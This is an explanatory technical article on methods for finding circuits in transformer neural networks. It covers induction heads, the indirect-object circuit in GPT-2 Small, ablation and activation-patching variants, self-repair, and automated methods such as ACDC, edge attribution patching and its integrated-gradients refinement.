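# Methods for finding circuits in neural networks, including susceptibility-based methods

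## What a circuit is

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a neural network that carries out one of the network's behaviours, such as completing a repeated name or detecting a curve in an image. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights (the numbers that determine its computation), and nobody writes down what those weights do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) compares the work to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. Most now study transformers, the architecture behind language models.

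### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. It predicts the next token. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. It is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers added.

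Layers come in two types. An attention layer holds several attention heads that run in parallel, and the heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices. Write x_i for the stream at position i. The head computes a query W_Q x_i at the position it writes to, and a key W_K x_j at each position j up to and including i. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, it then works as follows:

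score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here A_ij is the attention from position i to position j. It is computed by applying softmax to the scores, so the attention weights from each position are positive and sum to one. The query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices (W_V and W_O) determine what information is moved. The product W_O W_V, written W_OV below, describes the combined effect of W_V and W_O.

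A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back into the stream. The units in the middle are its neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training lowers the average loss.

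### The network as a graph

Since every component adds its output to a shared sum, researchers can split a later component's input into separate contributions, one from each earlier component. They can then draw the model as a computational graph, with components as nodes and an edge from one component to another wherever the later one reads the earlier one's output. Edges can skip layers. The graph gets large quickly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) works with about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by present standards. The paper also points out that researchers can choose the graph's level of detail. A coarse graph has heads and MLP layers as nodes. A finer one can separate the query, key and value inputs of each head, or give every neuron or token position its own node.

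A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, defined relative to a behaviour and a set of inputs that elicit it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers choose a dataset of prompts that represents a task, then ablate every node and edge outside the subgraph, for example by replacing their activations with zero or an average. The circuit is faithful if the model behaves as before on the dataset. In practice, researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, often 80% or more, on held-out prompts.

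This definition includes the dataset, so a circuit that explains repeated surnames in English prose may not hold for source code. The subgraph also has to be small, because the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself but explains nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which defines a circuit as a causal graph that reproduces the model's outputs on a task, similarly notes that a trivial one always exists. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use an operational definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accept that the circuit found then depends on the method. Their results give further reason to doubt that a model has only one circuit per task.

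### From curve detectors to attention heads

The idea of a circuit began with image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights between them. A feature was a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron.

Their simplest example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. A curve neuron takes much of its input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a 5-by-5 grid of weights. When an earlier detector has the same orientation as the curve neuron, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The curve neuron therefore fires when the earlier detectors detect a matching tangent at each point along the curve. To test this explanation,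 the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their description, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

Other neurons responded to several different things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and noted that they make circuits harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

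Circuit analysis of language models required different units from the work on image networks. Transformers have attention heads, which those image networks lack, and the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream need not mean anything because the stream has no preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues used attention heads as their components and multiplied weight matrices together along each path from input token to output logit. They studied only models with at most two layers and no MLPs, a severe restriction because MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

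*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes how the meaning of "circuit" has since broadened from features and weights to more or less any collection of components and connections, and reports that researchers still debate what should count as a component. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows nodes to be either computational components, such as attention heads, or representational units, such as features.

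### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit in a transformer continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. After the tokens A B ... A, it predicts B. For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", "ley" is a good prediction for the next token.

In a two-layer attention-only model, two heads do this together. The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends one step back at every position and copies the token there into the residual stream. The second-layer head is the induction head. In the four-token text A B C A, its query at position 4 encodes the current token, A, and its keys encode the tokens that the previous-token head copied.

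| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Matches the query for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The match is at position 2. The induction head attends to that position, reads the token B from its embedding, and writes it to position 4 in a form that raises the logit for B.

The algebra is short. Write e_A for the embedding of A. After the first layer, the stream at position 2 contains e_B + W_OV e_A, where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. The induction head's score from position 4 to position 2 therefore contains the term

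(W_Q e_A) · (W_K W_OV e_A)

and training has shaped these matrices so that the term is large whenever the two tokens are the same, whichever token it is. If a match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the softmax puts about 98% of the attention on position 2. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys.

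Neither head can predict B alone. At position 4, the previous-token head supplies C, the token just before, which doesn't help. Without the previous-token head, the induction head's keys would encode only each position's own token, so a query for A would match the first A and the head would copy A instead of B.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that this limit applies to single attention layers in general. For a one-layer transformer to solve the task on texts of length n, the product of its number of heads, its embedding dimension and its bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers with one head each need precision that grows only with the logarithm of n. The proof uses the transformer to send a message from Alice, who holds k bits, to Bob, who holds the number of the bit he wants. They interleave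 their data into one text so that the correct induction output is Bob's bit. A one-layer head only forms a weighted average, so Alice can compress her share of it into a few numbers and send them to Bob. Across all the heads, these numbers must total at least k bits, because Alice cannot send Bob a shorter message.

One-layer models instead learn a table of associations. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, on reaching "R", attend back to "Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. This resembles induction, but it works only for combinations the weights already store. It also produces errors, since a single head that makes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" more likely must do the same for "keep ... in bay". Because the induction circuit needs no such table, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by running models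 on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are useless.

The two-head account is still a simplification. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests it on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and feeding the induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213. Restoring the correct text only along the paths that the standard account names recovered 90% of the gap when this restriction applied to the values alone, with the queries and keys left intact. It recovered 79% when applied to the keys alone, 51% when applied to the queries alone, and 35% when applied to all three at once.

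Most of the missing part came from other first-layer heads. Some attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the match can involve several recent tokens rather than one. One account that allows for this recovered 86%, and a less specific one recovered 91%. Elhage and colleagues later found a software bug and similarly corrected their own diagram to show that two of their induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The standard account therefore describes the main route correctly but leaves out other information these heads use.

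### Components, wiring and algorithm

Researchers use "circuit" to mean three different things: a list of components, the connections between them, or a human-readable algorithm. In the induction example, the components are the previous-token head and the induction head, and the first head feeds the keys of the second. The algorithm is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it.

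A list of components does not determine how they are connected. If the previous-token head fed the induction head's values instead of its keys, the same two heads would copy the token before the attended position, which is a different computation. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the chosen components gave up to 85 percentage points higher accuracy than keeping only the connections that the search had selected. A list of components can therefore look like an adequate explanation even when the selected connections are not.

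Different wirings can implement the same algorithm. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention a second way to build induction heads, available to models that store position information in the residual stream. Finding the wiring also doesn't explain the algorithm. Conmy and colleagues treat explaining the components as a separate task that starts after the subgraph is found, and *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, automates the search but not the interpretation. Because a circuit is defined as a subgraph, a method that reports finding one has usually found only the wiring.

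### Perturbing activations and perturbing weights

An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input. A weight is a number that is fixed once training ends and is used to process every input. Researchers can perturb either, and they learn different things from each.

Replacing the induction head's output at the second "urs" with its output on an unrelated text weakens the prediction of "ley" in that one passage and doesn't affect the model on other texts. Slightly changing the head's key matrix instead slightly changes its matching in every text with a repetition, and perhaps in texts where the head does something else, so the effect only makes sense as an average over data. The two kinds of intervention are equivalent in one extreme case, since setting a head's output matrix to zero is the same as zeroing its output on all inputs.

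Susceptibility methods work with weights, whereas most circuit-finding methods perturb activations. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a component as a subset of the weights and measures how the loss associated with moving those weights responds when the data distribution shifts slightly. In a small two-layer transformer, this separated the induction circuit from other heads. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that the susceptibility is a derivative, so it describes the response to a very small change, not the effect of removing a component.

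### Units, score and inputs

Every method, whichever kind of perturbation it uses, requires a choice of units, a score that ranks them, and inputs on which to compute the score. Conmy and colleagues found much the same choices in the earlier studies they surveyed. One of those studies examined how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Its units were attention heads and MLP layers. It measured success as the probability of endings above 17 minus the probability of the rest, and scored each component by how much patching it changed that difference. Its inputs were many such sentences, paired with altered ones whose start year gave no reason to avoid any particular ending. Baker and colleagues use blocks of weights as units and a susceptibility as the score. Their inputs are a broad body of text together with a slight shift towards, for example, legal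 documents or code.

Each of these choices affects which circuit a method finds. Sharkey and colleagues argue that heads and neurons are poor units for dividing a network because heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, so each node in a graph of heads may do several unrelated jobs. The score determines which components count as important. For example, a head that lowers the probability of the right answer may rank high or low depending on whether the method keeps the sign. The choice of inputs can also hide mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* points out that the standard workflow returns one circuit per dataset, so it can't show when a model handles half the prompts by one mechanism and half by another.

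## Finding components by intervention

The most direct way to learn whether a component matters to a behaviour is to change its output while the model runs and see how the prediction changes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used this approach to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. The paper called this task indirect object identification (IOI), and it has become the standard test case for circuit-finding methods.

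Their score was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so a component that only makes names in general more likely doesn't affect the score.

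### Ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt, then running the later layers as usual. Ablation methods differ in which replacement value they use.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference dataset. This removes only what varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset matters. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that some name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, such as "When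 Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it took on another prompt. The argument for it, cited by Conmy and colleagues, is that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations it could actually produce. Resampling makes the results noisy, since each replacement prompt gives a somewhat different answer, so researchers have to average over several.

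*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a fourth replacement value, the constant that minimizes the model's loss. Gradient descent can find this constant approximately. Ablation can raise the loss by removing the component's information, or by giving later layers a value that disrupts their computation. The optimal constant minimizes the second effect. The paper proves that no other replacement that does not depend on the prompt gives a smaller rise in loss, and finds that the replacement value caused most of the rise under older methods. A large drop in performance under zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component carries much information.

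### Activation patching in both directions

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, including contributions unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Ablating an MLP layer might change the answer because the layer helps identify the landmark, or because it processes English text. Activation patching distinguishes these cases by using a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the logits move from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. Components that process English text do the same thing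 on both prompts, so patching them has no effect.

Call the prompt that elicits the behaviour clean and the contrasting prompt corrupted. Researchers can patch in either direction:

- Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.
- Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour disappears, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.

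The two directions aren't symmetric. Suppose component C produces the answer either when the outputs of A and B are both present (an AND gate) or when at least one is (an OR gate).

| Gate | Noise A alone | Denoise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND | answer lost | no change |
| OR | no change | answer restored |

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate and denoising finds neither, while the reverse is true for an OR gate. When a search tests components in sequence, its result can also depend on the order. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a greedy denoising search on an AND gate with inputs A and B. Restoring A changes nothing, so the search discards A and leaves its clean value in place. Restoring B then completes the gate, and the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A.

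A late component can be sufficient to restore the answer under denoising even if it does very little of the computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because its clean value already includes the information the head copied.

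Patching and ablation can disagree even when no gates are involved. Suppose a model answers yes when a sum is positive, and on some prompt two components contribute −0.5 each, for a total of −1. Ablating either one to zero leaves −0.5, so the answer is still no. If each component would contribute +1 on a contrasting prompt, patching either one gives +0.5 and flips the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for any number of components from two upwards, there are cases where patching any single component flips the decision but ablating any single component does not. In these cases, a report based on only one of the two tests would be misleading.

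### Path patching

Patching a head affects everything downstream of it, so the result doesn't show which connection carried the effect. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only the direct route from a sender (a head) to a receiver (the queries of a later head, for example, or the final logits):

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the contrasting prompt, saving all activations from both.
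2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value on the contrasting prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Recompute the MLP layers, and record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, giving the receiver the recorded input and computing everything after it normally. Measure the change in the score.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route that passes through them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two structures that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching from A to the output has an effect only in the second structure. A drop in the score therefore shows that one connection, rather than one component, is necessary on these prompts.

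### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched the direct path from each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to the logits, using the three-name sentences as the contrast. Patching three heads caused large drops in the logit difference, and patching two others caused large increases. They then looked for the heads that affected the queries of the first three, and for the heads that affected those heads in turn. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

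| Class | Heads | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first, marking a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | mark the same repeat by attending to the token after the first "John" |
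| Previous token heads | 2 | copy "John" one position forward for the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues checked several of these roles separately. They passed name tokens through the name movers' value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

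The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. To separate them, the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences where one signal or both had changed. Writing P for the position signal (1 if original, −1 if inverted) and T for the token signal (1 if original, 0 if random, −1 if inverted), they found

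logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

Inverting the position signal alone lowered the measured score from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now ranked "John" higher. Induction heads normally help to predict the next token, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John".

The explanation predicts that repeating both names will make the model choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

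### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for testing the whole circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when every head outside C is mean-ablated. A backslash means "without".

**Faithfulness** requires the gap between the model's score and the circuit's score, |F(M) − F(C)|, to be small. The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's score. Such figures depend partly on the choice of ablation, and this one also depends on MLP layers that the researchers left intact.

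**Completeness** requires the circuit C to respond like the full model M when the same parts are removed from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. The gap was small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads, but a greedy search for large gaps found some of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original score. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

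**Minimality** requires every head v in C to matter once some set K of other circuit heads is removed, meaning that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. For example, with three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scored 1.01, and removing the last one lowered this to 0.24. Every head passed at a threshold of 1% of the full model's score, but the weakest backup heads changed the score only from 0.45 to 0.41.

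A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it would be the better explanation if faithfulness were the only criterion. But it was much easier to show that this circuit was incomplete, because removing random sets or whole classes of heads hurt it far more than it hurt the full model. The 26-head circuit is more complete, but the greedy search shows that it is still missing something.

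### Two components that can each do the job

Completeness needs a separate test because components can be redundant. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the right name, and the score is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does.

| Heads working | Score | Drop from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 |
| A only | 3 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 3 |

Ablating either head alone doesn't change the score, but ablating both reduces it from 3 to 0. Ranking heads by single ablations would therefore rank A and B the same as heads that do nothing. Denoising would find them, because restoring either one in a run where both have failed brings the score back to 3.

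Neither ablating components one at a time nor denoising would find a backup that is inactive in the clean run. Suppose A normally supplies all 3 points of the performance metric, while B writes nothing unless A is missing and then replaces 70% of A's contribution. Ablating A lowers the metric by 0.9, ablating B doesn't change it, and ablating both lowers it by 3. Denoising copies B's clean activation into a corrupted run, but that activation is zero, so denoising also ranks B as irrelevant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built only from these can distinguish them.

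GPT-2 Small's backup name movers come close to this. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own prompts. The score fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

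The MLP layers show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP layer after the first without much harm to performance on the task, but removing all of them lowered the score to −1.1.

### Measuring self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so leads the network to develop spare capacity. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

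Researchers compared two quantities on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation may also disrupt later layers, which would make the total effect larger. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more after the ablation, and the rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

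Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to individual heads on ordinary text, using the definition

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair, the amount the rest of the model makes up for, is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

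The repair is usually partial, which limits the harm to circuit finding. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one generally stands out even when ablation understates its effect. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components. They also observe informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, which may be part of why the induction circuit was relatively easy to find.

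### States the model never visits

Some of this repair may be an artefact of ablation. An ablated model contains combinations of activations that no input might ever produce, and training did not optimise its behaviour on such combinations. Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence supports this objection. Transformers apply LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream, before the unembedding. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what the other components wrote, including their contributions to the correct answer's logit. That logit partly recovers even though no other component has taken over the removed head's function. They roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. For one head of Pythia-160M, the amplification occurred on every token they examined under zero ablation and on 91% under resampling, so resampling reduces the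 problem but doesn't eliminate it.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention, including activation patching, push activations outside their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless, or it can produce the right output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To test for the second case, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds pathways to a pretrained model that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the researchers know which interventions are misleading and can check whether a detector catches them.

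The artefact explanation looks weak for the IOI backup heads, though. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's scaling at its normal values during ablation, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much as it did when the scaling could change. Rushing and Nanda also note that these heads sometimes move names on ordinary text without any ablation.

Compensation occurs in intact models too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the correction grew with the strength of the earlier layer's output. In such a model, ablating a layer would also weaken the correction that follows, which would look like repair. But the pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it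 can't explain the backup name movers.

### Ablating components together

Resampling addresses unnatural activations but does nothing about redundancy, which requires removing several components at once. Gong and colleagues do this in two stages. They first remove a known set S, such as the three name movers. Then they score every other head u by how much its importance has grown:

growth of u = (effect of ablating u with S removed) − (effect of ablating u with S present)

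In the example with the partial backup, B's effect is 0 while A works and 2.1 once A is removed, so its growth is 2.1. A head whose effect is the same with and without A has a growth of zero. The actual method measures an effect as the squared size of the change in the whole output distribution, but it compares effects in the same way.

On the IOI task, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. Adding the eight top-scoring heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker, as the score's rank correlation with directly measured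 repair was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

The method also needs someone to supply the starting set S. Without it, GPT-2 Small's 144 heads give 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to ablate, and its graph of connections is far larger. Even testing connections one at a time is slow in a big model, so researchers often approximate patching with gradients.

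## Scoring every connection automatically

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which paths to patch in GPT-2 Small. Conmy and colleagues automated that choice with Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that tests every edge in the computational graph. Most later methods are designed to get similar information with far less computation.

### A greedy search over edges

ACDC needs a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

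1. Take the next node, beginning with the output, and pick one edge that enters it.
2. Replace what that edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier replacements in place, and run the model.
3. Compare the predictions with the full model's using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence rose by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
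5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and three edges enter the output. Patching the first edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.40, so ACDC keeps it. Patching the second raises the divergence from 0 to only 0.02, so ACDC removes it. With the second still patched, patching the third raises the divergence from 0.02 to 0.06. This increase of 0.04 is below τ, so ACDC removes the third edge too, even though the total divergence is now above τ. Small increases can therefore add up over thousands of removals. If these removals leave a head with no route to the output, patching the edges into that head has no effect, so ACDC removes those edges as well.

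On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues scored the indirect object task by logit difference, ACDC missed the negative name movers because removing them improves the score. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Its results also depended on which values replaced the original activations. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.

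The larger problem is time, because ACDC needs one run per edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC took more than five hours on one H100 GPU for GPT-2 Small with 200 prompts, and more than eleven hours with 400. CodeLlama-13B has 3.87 million edges, about 120 times as many as GPT-2 Small, and each run takes over 100 times as much compute. At that rate, the same search would take about eight years.

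### One gradient for all the edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced as an automatic circuit finder, estimates the result of every patch without running it. Take an edge from a source u to a target v. Write z_u for the source's output on the clean prompt, z'_u for its output on the corrupted prompt, h_v for the target's input and M for the score, such as the logit difference. Since h_v is a sum of contributions from earlier components, patching the edge changes it by exactly z'_u − z_u. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

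change in M ≈ (z'_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂h_v

where the gradient ∂M/∂h_v comes from the clean run. For example, let the source's output change from (2, 1) to (0, 1), and let the gradient at the target be (0.3, −5). The estimate is (−2 × 0.3) + (0 × −5) = −0.6, so patching this edge should lower the score by about 0.6. The score is very sensitive to the second coordinate, but this source doesn't change it, so it contributes nothing.

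EAP saves computation because the gradient term depends only on the target v. All edges into v share it, and a single backward pass computes it for every v. EAP therefore needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, plus a dot product per edge. Researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top ones.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks that researchers had already analysed by hand, measuring how well each method separated the edges in the published circuit from the rest. EAP did better on two of the three. Running ACDC on the subgraph left after EAP had removed edges improved the result further. The test is limited because the hand-found circuits may contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

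### Where the estimate fails

A Taylor expansion is accurate for small changes, but clean and corrupted activations can differ by a large amount. Suppose the score depends on one activation a through M = tanh(a), which is steep near a = 0 and flattens as a grows. If a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the score from 0.995 to 0. The gradient at a = 3 is only 0.0099, so EAP estimates a change of −3 × 0.0099 = −0.03. EAP would correctly estimate a linear effect of −0.10 on another edge, and would therefore rank that edge above this one even though its true effect is about a tenth as large.

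Swapping the two prompts makes EAP overestimate the change instead. The clean activation is now 0, where the gradient is 1, so EAP predicts a rise of 3 when the true rise is 0.995.

Syed and colleagues found errors of the second kind on the Docstring task, in which a small transformer predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The model is small enough that they could patch every edge and compare the results with EAP's estimates. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so the true effects were about half the size of the estimates. For the worst outliers, they moved the edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The score changed quickly at first and then flattened, as in the swapped example. These outliers all came from the embeddings, and they suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is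 an unusual input for the later layers.

EAP can still find useful circuits with estimates this poor, because it only needs to rank the important edges near the top. It fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence from the model's own clean predictions. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge scores zero.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

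Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring which parts of an input matter. For a function of one variable, the exact change between two points equals the distance times the average gradient between them. EAP uses the gradient at one end. Sampling it at several points on the way gives a better estimate. In the tanh example, five equal steps from the corrupted value to the clean one give:

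| Step | Activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.712 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.010 |

The average gradient is 0.233, so the estimate is −3 × 0.233 = −0.70. This is much closer to the true value of −0.995 than the earlier estimate of −0.03, and it ranks the edge correctly. Fifty steps would give −0.97. In the swapped case, five steps lower the estimate from 3 to 1.29.

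In a network, the method (EAP-IG) blends the token embeddings of the two prompts. With e for the clean embeddings, e' for the corrupted ones and n steps, the score is

(z'_u − z_u) · (1/n) Σ_k ∂M/∂h_v, with the gradient taken at e' + (k/n)(e − e')

for k from 1 to n. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method costs roughly five times as much as EAP. It also works with the KL divergence, because the gradient is zero only at the clean end of the path.

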